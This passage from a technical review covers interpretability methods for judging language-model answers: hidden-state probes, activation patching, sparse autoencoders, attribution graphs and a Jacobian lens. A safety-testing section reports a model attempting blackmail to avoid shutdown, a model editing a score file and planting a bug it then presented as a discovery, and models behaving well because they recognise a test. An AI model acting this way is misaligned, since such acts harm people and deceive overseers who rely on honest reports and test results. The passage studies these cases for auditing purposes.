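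Li and colleagues measured how much hidden states add to what the output shows for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the open-recall task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or a software weakness and writes its catalogue number, such as "CWE-79". The answer counts as wrong if it contains a number that is not in the catalogue, but a real number for the wrong weakness counts as right. In the other task, the model answers multiple-choice questions with four options.

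The output-side baseline combines five kinds of information:

- the catalogue number or option that the model chose
- the form of the answer, such as its length
- the wording of the answer
- token probabilities and the agreement between repeated samples
- the prompt

Because these come in different formats, the researchers trained a separate logistic regression on each one, then a final regression on the five resulting scores. To add hidden states, they gave the final regression a sixth score, from a linear probe. They kept everything else the same, so any improvement comes from the probe.

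| Model and task | Probe alone | Output side | Both | Added gain | Share of the gap to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.944 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.0016 | 14% |
| Llama, recall | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.0040 | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.850 | 0.0277 | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.792 | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.0387 | 17% |

The probes scored higher on recall than on multiple choice, but they improved on the baseline much less on recall because that baseline was already so high. For Qwen, the catalogue number alone gives an AUROC of 0.983 and the full baseline gives 0.989, so even a perfect detector could add only 0.011. The last column divides each gain by the largest gain possible. By that measure, hidden states helped about equally on both tasks.

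A better probe still added little. Li and colleagues turned each of Qwen's catalogue numbers into a separate statement that the number exists, then probed the model's hidden states on that statement. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but its added gain rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

The baseline may score high on recall partly because the same catalogue numbers appear in the training and test data, so a classifier can learn which invented ones Qwen tends to produce. When the researchers divided the numbers into five groups and tested on one group at a time, the baseline fell to 0.809 and the gain from adding hidden states rose to 0.029 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.043). This version also changed the labels and the hidden states, so the two gains are not directly comparable, but hidden states may add more when the answers did not appear in the training data.

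### What belongs in the baseline

Leaving a useful signal out of the baseline makes hidden states look more valuable than they are. When Li and colleagues removed token probabilities and repeated samples, the baseline score for Qwen on multiple choice fell from 0.820 to 0.568. The gain from adding hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257, even though the combined detector's score fell from 0.849 to 0.825.

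Llama's written explanations had a similar effect. The original baseline included only the text of the chosen option. Qwen usually replied with a single letter, but a typical reply from Llama was 886 characters long. Adding the full reply to the baseline reduced the gain from using hidden states from 0.060 to 0.039 for Llama, but barely changed it for Qwen.

Simple features of the text can also be a strong baseline for long answers. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) studied two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, on hard maths problems. Each model wrote 144,000 reasoning traces, the working before the final answer. A probe on the hidden states predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one using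 only 11 features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, how many sentences it wrote and where the final answer appeared.

Adding the probe's score to these features raised the AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041. The researchers had decided in advance that a probe must beat the best baseline by 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states, so this probe did not qualify. The text baseline also did not include token probabilities or repeated samples, and including them might have reduced the gain further.

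Hard questions produce more wrong answers, so a probe can predict errors by recognising hard questions without detecting anything about how the model is handling them. Kirin (2026) tested this in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion weights. A looped model runs every token through the same layers several times before it predicts the next token. Ouro-RLTT makes four passes through 48 layers, and the probe used hidden states from all four passes.

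The questions were logic puzzles with a few facts and rules, and the model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin averaged the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each answer, and kept only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. The result looks quite different on a second set of 1,164 puzzles, where Kirin also tried a baseline with facts about the question, such as the length of the proof it needs:

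| Baseline | AUROC of the baseline | With hidden states | Added gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

The smaller gain could be zero. The test set contained only 59 wrong answers, and the result depended on how the computer broke ties when dividing the questions into groups. Of 31 ways to break the ties, 16 gave an interval entirely above zero.

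Kirin also corrected the method between the two rows, so difficulty doesn't explain the whole drop from 0.153 to 0.053. In the first row, Kirin compressed 24,576 activations and the two token-probability features together, which left the two features with almost no weight, so the "combined" detector was practically the probe alone. In the second row, Kirin compressed only the activations and added the other features afterwards.

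Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question rules out question difficulty as an explanation. In 73 such pairs, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for token probabilities and question features, so the probe detects something besides difficulty. But a simple classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt and the same 48 tokens got 75% of the pairs right, so an evaluator could have found the signal in the visible text.

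The signal may come from the model reaching a conclusion too early. In most pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion earlier than the right one. The probe was right in 76% of those pairs, but in the others it was right only 52% of the time, which is close to guessing. Kirin found no clear signal within questions on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, or in a related version of the model.

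Earlier versions of the same study cut each answer just before the line marked "FINAL ANSWER" and mistakenly described the probe's result as a prediction made before the answer. Kirin checked 1,557 of these answers and found that 56% contained the right conclusion before that line. On those answers, the probe could have been checking a conclusion instead of predicting one.

### Detecting an error and predicting its effect

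Detecting that something has gone wrong inside a model and predicting that its final answer will be wrong are different tasks. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* measured both on arithmetic problems with two to four steps. The researchers replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one and let the model continue. For example, if the first step asked for the price of 12 boxes at £5 each, the planted answer might be £61 instead of £60, and the next step might ask for the price after a discount.

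A linear probe distinguished problems with a planted error from clean ones almost perfectly, with a best AUROC between 0.985 and 0.997 for each of the five models (one of them a reasoning mode of another). Among only the problems with a planted error, the same probe's scores predicted whether the error made the final answer wrong at about chance, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53.

A probe can detect planted errors perfectly and still be unable to predict which corrupted problems end badly. For example, a probe that gives every clean problem a score of 0.1 and every corrupted one 0.9 detects planted errors with an AUROC of 1. But its AUROC for predicting which corrupted problems end badly is 0.5, which is chance level, because they all have the same score.

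The second result supports only a narrow conclusion. The researchers trained the probe to detect planted errors, and a probe trained to predict spoiled answers might do better. They also counted an answer as spoiled only if the model solved the clean version of the problem, and the models without the reasoning mode solved just 23% to 31% of the clean problems. Spoiled answers were therefore uncommon, and the comparison group included many problems that the model got wrong with or without the planted error.

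The near-perfect detection needs some caution too, because planting an error changes the text. A probe might respond to unusual digits, units or lengths instead of recognising a mistake. The researchers ran two controls:

- They kept all versions of a problem on the same side of the split between training and test data. This changed the AUROC by at most 0.003, so the probe had not simply memorised individual problems.
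- They trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on a fifth. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every type and every model.

The second control is most convincing for answers that are off by one, where the AUROC ranged from 0.916 to 0.992. Answers ten times too large and answers in the wrong unit gave an AUROC of 1.00, but they also look odd in the text itself. Even an off-by-one answer may stand out, because the problems draw their prices and rates from fixed lists. Correct results could therefore often be round numbers, which would make an answer such as 61 look unusual.

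A probe on the model's input vectors, averaged over the prompt, already had an AUROC of about 0.91. No layer has computed anything at that point, so this signal must come from the words and numbers themselves. A probe on only the last token was at chance before the first layer and rose by about 0.4 after it, so the network does carry information about the error forward. Training an ordinary text classifier on the same prompts would show how much of the detection requires hidden states, but the paper compares the probe only with statistics of the token probabilities, the best of which reached 0.69.

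### Which failures a probe misses

Wrong answers differ in whether another attempt would help. To sort them, Subhnil and colleagues used rollouts, restarting the model from various points in a trace that had ended in a wrong answer and recording how often the new continuations reached the right one. They ran 8 continuations from most points and 16 from some.

If $V_t$ is the success rate from step $t$, the best reachable value is the highest rate at that step or any later one:

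$$V_t^*=\max_{t'\ge t}V_{t'}$$

A trace becomes unrecoverable at the first step where $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or less. Suppose the success rates, starting from the bare problem, are 0.6, 0.1, 0.5, 0.05 and 0. The best reachable values, $V_t^*$, are then 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.05 and 0, so the trace becomes unrecoverable at the fourth point. The dip to 0.1 at the second point does not count because the success rate rises to 0.5 at the third.

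The table shows the three types of failure. A probe "misses" a wrong answer if it gives the answer at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Type of failure | When the trace was recoverable | Share of wrong traces, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Never | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Ruined by one step | At first, but not after some step | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | At every point checked | 9% | 49% | 47% |

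The probe missed most of the wrong answers even though it was well calibrated. This was possible because most of the traces were right. If the probe gives 100 traces a 70% chance of being right and 30 of them are wrong, it is perfectly calibrated on those traces but misses all 30 wrong ones at a cutoff of 50%. A higher cutoff would catch more wrong answers but also raise more false alarms.

Near misses are easier to catch, probably because a model that could still have reached the right answer at any point was less settled on the wrong one. Similarly, Orgad and colleagues found that in short answers, errors a model repeated across samples were harder to identify from hidden states than errors that varied. This suggests that probes will be less able to catch the errors that resampling misses.

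The hidden states may still contain the missing information. Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same hidden states, using the rollouts' success rates as labels for wrong traces. This probe reversed the first probe's ranking of near misses and traces ruined by one step. In the larger model, the first probe was more confident in the ruined trace than in the near miss 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the second. The second probe's design differed in other ways, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal. It was also slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

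Finding the step that ruined a trace proved harder. The researchers compared their probes with a rule that uses only the trace's length. If a trace has $L$ steps, numbered from 0, the rule picks

$$t=\text{round}\bigl(f(L-1)\bigr)$$

where $f$ is a single number fitted to other traces. With $f=0.75$ and 21 steps, it picks step 15. The rule does fairly well because the fatal step usually comes late, typically 70% to 75% of the way through.

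For the 4B model, a probe trained to find the step came within two steps of it 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. The probe scored below the rule in all ten training runs. For the 8B model, a different probe reached 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

The probes may have learned something that the scores do not reflect. Averaging the predictions of five probes for the 4B model beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points under one training setup, though not clearly under another. The labels are also noisy, since each depends on a few rollouts. Because of an indexing error, the researchers often recorded hidden states slightly too early in the text. For about half of the traces, the state recorded for the final step came from an earlier step.

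### Acting on the signal

A detector can be useful even when it adds little to the AUROC, provided that someone can act on its alarms. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* tested three automatic responses. When the probe raised an alarm, the program told the model to recheck its work, regenerated the previous step, or sampled four versions of the next step and kept the one that the probe rated least suspicious. On 65 problems, Qwen2.5-3B had these results:

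| Response to an alarm | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Regenerate the previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Choose among four versions | 4 | 1 |

Regenerating the step corrected the most wrong answers but made nearly as many right answers wrong. Choosing among four versions was safer, and on Llama-3.1-8B it corrected four answers and made none wrong. These numbers are tiny, however. If each change were equally likely to help or harm, five changes would split four to one or more unevenly 37.5% of the time.

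Regenerating the previous step also reduced the share of problems on which the probe raised an alarm from nearly all to about a third, but accuracy did not improve by a comparable amount. The researchers take this as evidence that the signal the probe detects may not cause the wrong final answers.

Kirin had more success selecting outputs than changing them. Using a probe to choose which 30% of answers to withhold raised the accuracy of the rest by 4.2 percentage points. A probe could also pick correct answers from a set of finished ones more often than chance, but simple features such as length and token probabilities worked about as well. When several answers to a question were available, the early probe added nothing measurable beyond what their agreement already showed.

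Kirin tried to make the looped model generate better answers by pushing its hidden states in directions found with probes, starting new branches from altered states, and giving more passes to questions that the probe rated as hard. All of these attempts failed. By contrast, the corrections by Ravulapalli and colleagues raised accuracy on a task where every answer was a single word from a short list.

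The looped design did show when the information appears. In a separate test, Kirin trained probes to choose the best of several finished answers, where random choice would be right 28% of the time. At the eighth layer, the probe was right 40% of the time on the first pass, 56% on the second and 63% on the third. A similar probe worked on a standard transformer, so the information does not depend on the loops.

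### From AUROC to alerts

Suppose a deployed model gives 10,000 answers, of which 1% are faulty. A detector catches 90% of the faulty answers and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound ones. It produces 90 true alerts and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alerts are right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of faulty answers, $r$ the share of them that the detector catches and $a$ the false alarm rate, the precision is

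$$P=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+a(1-\pi)}$$

Whether a precision of 15% is good enough depends on how the flagged answers are used. A person who reviews all 585 will see 90 of the 100 faults, while 585 answers chosen at random would contain about 6. But a system that blocks every flagged answer would withhold more than five sound answers for each faulty one. Half of the alerts would be right if the false alarm rate fell to about 0.9%. If 10% of the answers were faulty, the same detector would have a precision of 67%.

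This example also helps to interpret a small added gain. Assume that the scores of faulty and sound answers follow normal distributions with the same spread. A detector's AUROC then determines how many false alerts it produces while catching 90 of the 100 faults. Here are the results for Qwen's AUROCs in the study by Li and colleagues:

| Task | Added gain | False alerts without hidden states | False alerts with hidden states |
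|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.0016 | about 250 | about 210 |
| Multiple choice | 0.0277 | about 4,850 | about 4,230 |

Under this assumption, a gain of 0.0016 would remove about a sixth of the false alerts on recall. The much larger gain on multiple choice would remove about an eighth, and the detector would still flag over 40% of the sound answers. A difference in AUROC therefore matters more when the baseline is close to 1. Li and colleagues did not measure false alerts at a fixed threshold, so the actual reductions could be larger or smaller.

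Another reason to use a linear probe is that it adds almost no computation, since the model computes its hidden states anyway. The output-side baseline needed six responses to each multiple-choice question. The probe alone did slightly better than this baseline on Qwen and clearly better on Llama, so a company that cannot afford repeated samples may prefer the probe, even if adding it to those samples would help little.

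A detector that takes little compute can also select which answers get a check that takes more. Suppose the second check runs only on the 585 answers the probe flagged out of 10,000, and that it confirms 90% of the true alerts and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. If its mistakes are independent of the probe's, 81 true alerts and about 25 false ones remain.

Two AI companies have described systems of this kind for detecting misuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that their work informed the probes Google uses on public versions of Gemini. They tested the probes on requests for help with cyberattacks and found that pairing a probe with a language model as a second judge gave good accuracy with little compute.

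Their main difficulty was that probes that worked on short prompts often failed on long ones. This can happen when a probe averages over the text, because a suspicious passage of 100 tokens makes up 10% of a 1,000-token prompt but only 0.1% of a 100,000-token prompt. The researchers designed probes that handle long prompts better, but they also needed varied training data to make the probes reliable on other kinds of conversation.

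Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that screens every exchange with little computation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The system combines linear probes on the model's activations with separate classifiers that read the text. It refused 0.05% of real traffic and needed about a fortieth of the computation of running a single large classifier on every exchange. Like Google's probes, it looks for dangerous content, not wrong answers.

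## Was a correct answer computed in the right way?

A probe can show that a hidden state contains the name of a database column, but not that the model uses the name to write its query. To test whether it does, researchers change something inside the model and check whether the output changes as it should. These experiments can reveal a faulty computation behind a correct answer, but several explanations often fit the same result.

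### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes three runs, shown here for a question about landmarks:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the program stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the program records the output.
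3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but the program replaces one activation with the stored one from the clean run. The later layers then run as usual.

If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the replaced activation affects the answer. Researchers often measure this with the logit difference, $LD$, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The fraction of the effect that the patch recovers is

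$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 2.6 in the patched run. The patch has recovered 5.6 of the 7-point gap between the clean and corrupted runs, or 80%. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the relevant information is at each stage.

Probabilities would be more misleading than logit differences, because equal changes in the logit difference can produce very different changes in probability. If "Paris" and "Rome" are the only candidates, raising the logit difference from −6 to −2 raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.2% to 12%, but the same increase from −2 to 2 raises it to 88%. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) therefore recommends using at least one measure that is roughly linear in the logits.

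The direction of the copying also matters. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean one is necessary. If two parts of a network can each supply the answer alone, restoring either one in the corrupted run is enough, but corrupting only one in the clean run leaves the answer unchanged. If the answer needs both parts, corrupting either one makes the network lose the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

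Researchers can also patch groups of positions. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how models recover from corrupted numbers in a prompt. It patches the corrupted positions and the intact ones separately at each layer. If patching the intact positions has an effect, the corruption has spread to them.

### Two text-to-SQL models

Habibi and colleagues use activation patching to grade models. They started with a small language model that knew only short children's stories and trained two copies to write SQL. One copy saw the table's schema with every training example and the other never did. The researchers tested both copies with and without schemas:

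| Training | Test | Exact match | Correct table and column names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without schemas | Without schemas | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| Without schemas | With schemas | 10.4% | 83.6% |
| With schemas | Without schemas | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| With schemas | With schemas | 94.0% | 99.1% |

The result in the first row is the reason for the study. A model that had never seen a schema still got 93.5% of the names right, so it must have learned which names usually go with which requests.

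To look for a mechanism that reads the schema, Habibi and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of prompts that differ in a single schema word. For each pair, they measured the logit difference between the correct and the incorrect name, and applied three rules:

1. **Sensitivity.** Changing the schema word must change the logit difference by more than 0.4.
2. **Recovery.** Copying the clean hidden state at that word's position, at some single layer, must recover at least 90% of the change.
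3. **Consistency.** The layer that most often achieves this across all examples must also achieve it in this one.

An example passes only if it meets all three rules. Suppose the logit difference is 3 with the correct schema word and 1 with the wrong one. If a patch at layer 1 raises the difference from 1 to 2.9, the patch recovers 95% of the gap, and the example meets the first two rules. It also meets the third if layer 1 is the most common layer overall. Each row of the next table covers 20 pairs.

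| Change to the schema word | Example | Passes, trained with schemas | Passes, trained without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, both column names in training | price, cost | 55% | 25% |
| Synonyms, neither a column name | mouse, rat | 80% | 45% |
| Unrelated, both column names | price, brand | 75% | 70% |
| Unrelated, neither a column name | mouse, car | 95% | 85% |
| Unrelated, one a column name | price, rat | 75% | 70% |
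| All | | 76% | 59% |

The model trained with schemas scores 21.9 percentage points higher on exact match, a wider gap than the 17 points between the models' pass rates under Habibi and colleagues' method. Habibi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their method separates the models better than standard scores do, because they put the gap in standard scores at only about 5 points. That figure matches the gap in the share of correct names (99.1% against 93.5%).

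The accuracy table also contains a good test of schema use that needs no access to activations. When the schema is withheld, one model's exact match falls from 94.0% to 0, so it clearly depends on the schema. The other model can do most of the task without it, reaching 72.1% exact match.

If the model trained without schemas has no mechanism for reading them, the method wrongly passed 59% of its examples. The patching test has to put a schema in the prompt, and this model never saw one in training, so some of its sensitivity may be a general response to an unfamiliar word. The formal version of the first rule also counts a change in either direction, so a model could meet it by preferring the correct name more when the schema is wrong.

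The second rule may add little to the first. The two prompts differ in one word, so before the first layer their hidden states differ only at that word's position. Copying the clean state at that position would give complete recovery in any model, because it turns the corrupted run into the clean run. Layers 0 to 2 accounted for 89% of the passes by the model trained with schemas, so many of these passes may show only that the model responds to the word. Habibi and colleagues contrast the 89% with 34% for the other model, but the 34% covers only that model's most common layer, not three layers. Patching at a later layer, or at the position where the model writes the column name, would be a harder test.

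The counts are also small. In two of the five categories, the models differ by one example, and 13 of the 17 extra passes come from the two kinds of synonyms. Treating the examples as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 30 percentage points for the overall difference.

The paper also gives conflicting effect sizes. In the text, changing the schema word shifted the logit difference by an average of 1.88 in the model trained with schemas and 0.65 in the other, a gap of 1.23. In the table, the overall gap is 0.93, which matches the average of the five category values listed there. For pairs like "price" and "rat", the gap is 2.35 in the text and 0.77 in the table. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, because both the text and the table show that training with schemas made the model more sensitive to them, and the pass rates differed by 10 to 20 points under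 other thresholds.

Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds need to be calibrated on models whose mechanism is already known. They limit their proposal to tasks with a well-defined intended method, such as looking up a name or parsing a sentence, because a task like writing a story has no single right mechanism.

### Sparse autoencoders

Copying a whole hidden state changes everything stored in it. To make a more precise change, researchers need smaller parts with a clear meaning. Individual neurons are rarely suitable, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

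A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few "features". It takes a hidden state $h$ with $N$ entries and computes $M$ feature activations $f$, where $M$ is larger than $N$, then uses them to rebuild the hidden state:

$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}f$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. In a common version, training minimises

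$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most feature activations towards 0. For example, an autoencoder could rebuild the hidden state $(3,3)$ from two features, one along each axis, with activations of 3 each and a total penalty of $6\lambda$. A single feature along the diagonal needs an activation of only about 4.2, so its penalty is about $4.2\lambda$. If the two coordinates usually rise together, training favours the diagonal feature.

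Researchers label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. A feature that is active on "Houston", "Lone Star State" and "Dallas" might get the label "Texas". Researchers can then raise or lower the feature's activation and see what the model does.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features influence each other as a model produces a particular output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder learns to reproduce the outputs of the network's multilayer perceptrons, the parts of each layer that process each position separately. Replacing the perceptrons with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" made largely of labelled features.

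To study one prompt, the researchers keep the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between positions. They also add error terms so that the replacement gives exactly the original output. With these parts fixed, the influences on a feature simply add up. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and a connection of weight $w_{s\to t}$ to feature $t$, its contribution is

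$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

If "Texas" contributes 3 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" and "say a capital" contributes 2, the feature's total input is 5. A graph of such contributions can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so a program removes the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%.

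Without the error terms, the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The error terms force the outputs to match, but the replacement may still compute them differently. The researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have found Texas first and then its capital, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and on to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features from a similar prompt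 about Oakland, the output changed to "Sacramento".

This is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate state. But the graph also contained a shortcut alongside the two-step path, so the model computed this answer partly by reasoning and partly by association, a mixture that a pass/fail verdict on its method would not capture.

A model can add correctly without using the method people learn at school. For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found one path that estimated the sum and another that computed its last digit from 6 and 9. An estimate in the low nineties and a final 5 together give 95. The same circuitry was active in very different contexts that involve adding numbers. The method works as long as the estimate is within about 5 of the true sum. If the estimate is sometimes further off, the model should make errors of exactly 10, which evaluators could look for in its answers.

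The researchers also found that the features that lead the model to decline a question were active by default, and that features for familiar names suppressed them. When asked about an invented person, Michael Batkin, the model declined to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, it made up a sport or hobby for him. This suggests that the model sometimes invents facts because a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model lacks the fact in question.

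Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. The graphs also don't show why the model moves information from one position to another, because the attention patterns are fixed. Some of the follow-up tests are weaker evidence than they appear, because the software holds the altered activations in place up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some effects before that layer match the graph. The researchers consider changes in the model's output the best evidence.

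### Unspoken intermediate steps

In July 2026, Anthropic published a cheaper way to look for intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which translates a hidden state into words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers measured how a small change in the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ at position $t$ affects the last layer's hidden state at the same or a later position $t'$, and averaged over 1,000 texts:

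$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$ approximates the state's average effect on the last layer. The model's usual output step then turns the result into a score for every token. The calculation needs no labelled examples.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the values of the hidden state's "spider" and "ant" components, so that 5 and 1, for example, would become 1 and 5, and left the rest of the hidden state unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

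They repeated this on 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate fact. The exchange produced the answer that fits the new fact in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The best layers for exchanging intermediate facts were earlier than the best layers for exchanging answers, which suggests that the model used the fact before it had the answer. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the "spider" component already contains some "8", so that the exchange changes the answer directly.

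On "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the model wrote out no working, but the lens showed 21, then 42 and then 49 as the layers progressed, which are the results of each step in order. Patching experiments confirmed that these layers mattered in the same order.

The same exchange can test whether the model uses what a probe finds. For 90 questions, the researchers averaged hidden states to find a direction for the intermediate fact, as one might when building a probe. They split this direction into a part made of lens words and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but exchanging it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Exchanging the remainder changed the answer as predicted in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the lens part from changing as a result.

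The method works less well outside these questions. In a broader test, the researchers made the same exchange across 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital, language or continent. The answer changed as predicted in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength. Failures were most common when the original concept was weakly present in the lens. The lens's vocabulary consists of single tokens, so it can miss concepts that take several words to name.

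Some computations also bypass these components. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states for questions about a Spanish passage, the model answered that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when they made the same change for a request to continue the passage, the model kept writing fluent Spanish. A word's absence from the lens output therefore does not prove that the model skipped a step.

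### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

How a model reached its output also matters in safety tests. In one, an AI assistant reads emails showing that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. A model passes if it doesn't blackmail the executive, but it might pass only because the scenario looks like a test.

Anthropic's researchers ran Sonnet 4.5 30 times on each of six versions of this scenario. It never attempted blackmail, but in 71% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed the lens components for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". After that, the model explicitly mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7%. In most of the remaining runs, it still declined on ethical grounds. Recognising the test was therefore one reason the model had not attempted blackmail, though not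 the main one.

The researchers also applied the lens to cases from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. In one case, the model was asked to improve a system's performance and instead edited the file that recorded the score. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed the false values. In another, the model failed to find a bug, inserted one itself and presented it as a discovery. "Panic" and "fake" appeared in the lens before the model wrote anything about deception.

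An earlier case comes from the system card for Opus 4.5, the report Anthropic published with that model. An auditor gave the model fabricated search results, and the model ignored them in its reply without explaining why. As the model read the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which indicates that the model recognised an attempt to manipulate it. These are all selected cases, so they can't show how often such words appear when nothing is wrong. The researchers recommend using the lens alongside other auditing tools, partly because it might miss well-practised kinds of misbehaviour.

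### Unstable features and competing explanations

An explanation in terms of sparse features depends on the autoencoder as well as on the model. Lee and colleagues describe researchers who trained an autoencoder on chat data and found a feature for refusing requests. The feature did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in 2025 that even autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features if they start from different random weights. Two evaluators could therefore examine the same model and report different features.

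Several explanations can also fit the same behaviour. Lee and colleagues extend their example of the Spanish translation "El doctor" by supposing that every doctor in the available data is a man, every man is a doctor, and one neuron causes the masculine "el". The neuron might detect doctors, which would mean the model infers gender from profession, or it might detect men, which would mean there is no such bias. Both explanations pass every test on this data, so an evaluator needs a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor, or a doctor whom the text identifies as a woman, to tell them apart.

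Patching can produce states the model would never otherwise reach. Suppose two activations always rise together, so that their normal values are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Patching only the first creates $(1,0)$, and later layers may react to it in ways they never do in ordinary use. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents software for examining the models that score answers during training, notes that setting activations to zero is especially likely to cause this problem. Copying an activation from another real prompt is usually safer but does not remove the risk. Habibi and colleagues also warn that a patch might restore the right answer through a pathway the model does not normally use.

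Lee and colleagues report that pushing activations in a feature's direction works on some inputs, fails on others and sometimes has side effects. In the Dallas example, replacing Texas with something other than a US state required a stronger push, perhaps because the later steps were less suited to the replacement.

Sparse features have also performed worse than expected in a direct comparison with ordinary probes. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested them on 113 classification datasets, including conditions with few examples, wrong labels and unfamiliar data, where features that separate concepts cleanly should help most. Sparse features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported the same year that simple linear probes detected harmful requests on unfamiliar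 data better than sparse features did, and the team gave sparse features a lower priority in its research.

These comparisons concern detection, where a label is available and only accuracy matters. A probe requires someone to decide in advance what to look for, while a sparse autoencoder can reveal a concept nobody thought of. But once an evaluator knows what to detect, the extra work of using an autoencoder is hard to justify.

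### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

Lee and colleagues argue that explaining a model's mechanism can be a form of evaluation, but only if the explanation meets three scientific standards:

- It must be falsifiable, so that some possible result would prove it wrong. "This feature is related to gender" is too vague. "Suppressing this feature will stop the model from choosing 'el' because of the word 'doctor'" can fail.
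- It must be reproducible. The same mechanism should turn up again when others repeat the analysis, and it should hold for somewhat different inputs.
- It must be predictive, which means that it forecasts how the model will behave in conditions nobody has tested yet.

They judge that none of four common families of methods currently meets all three:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
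|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
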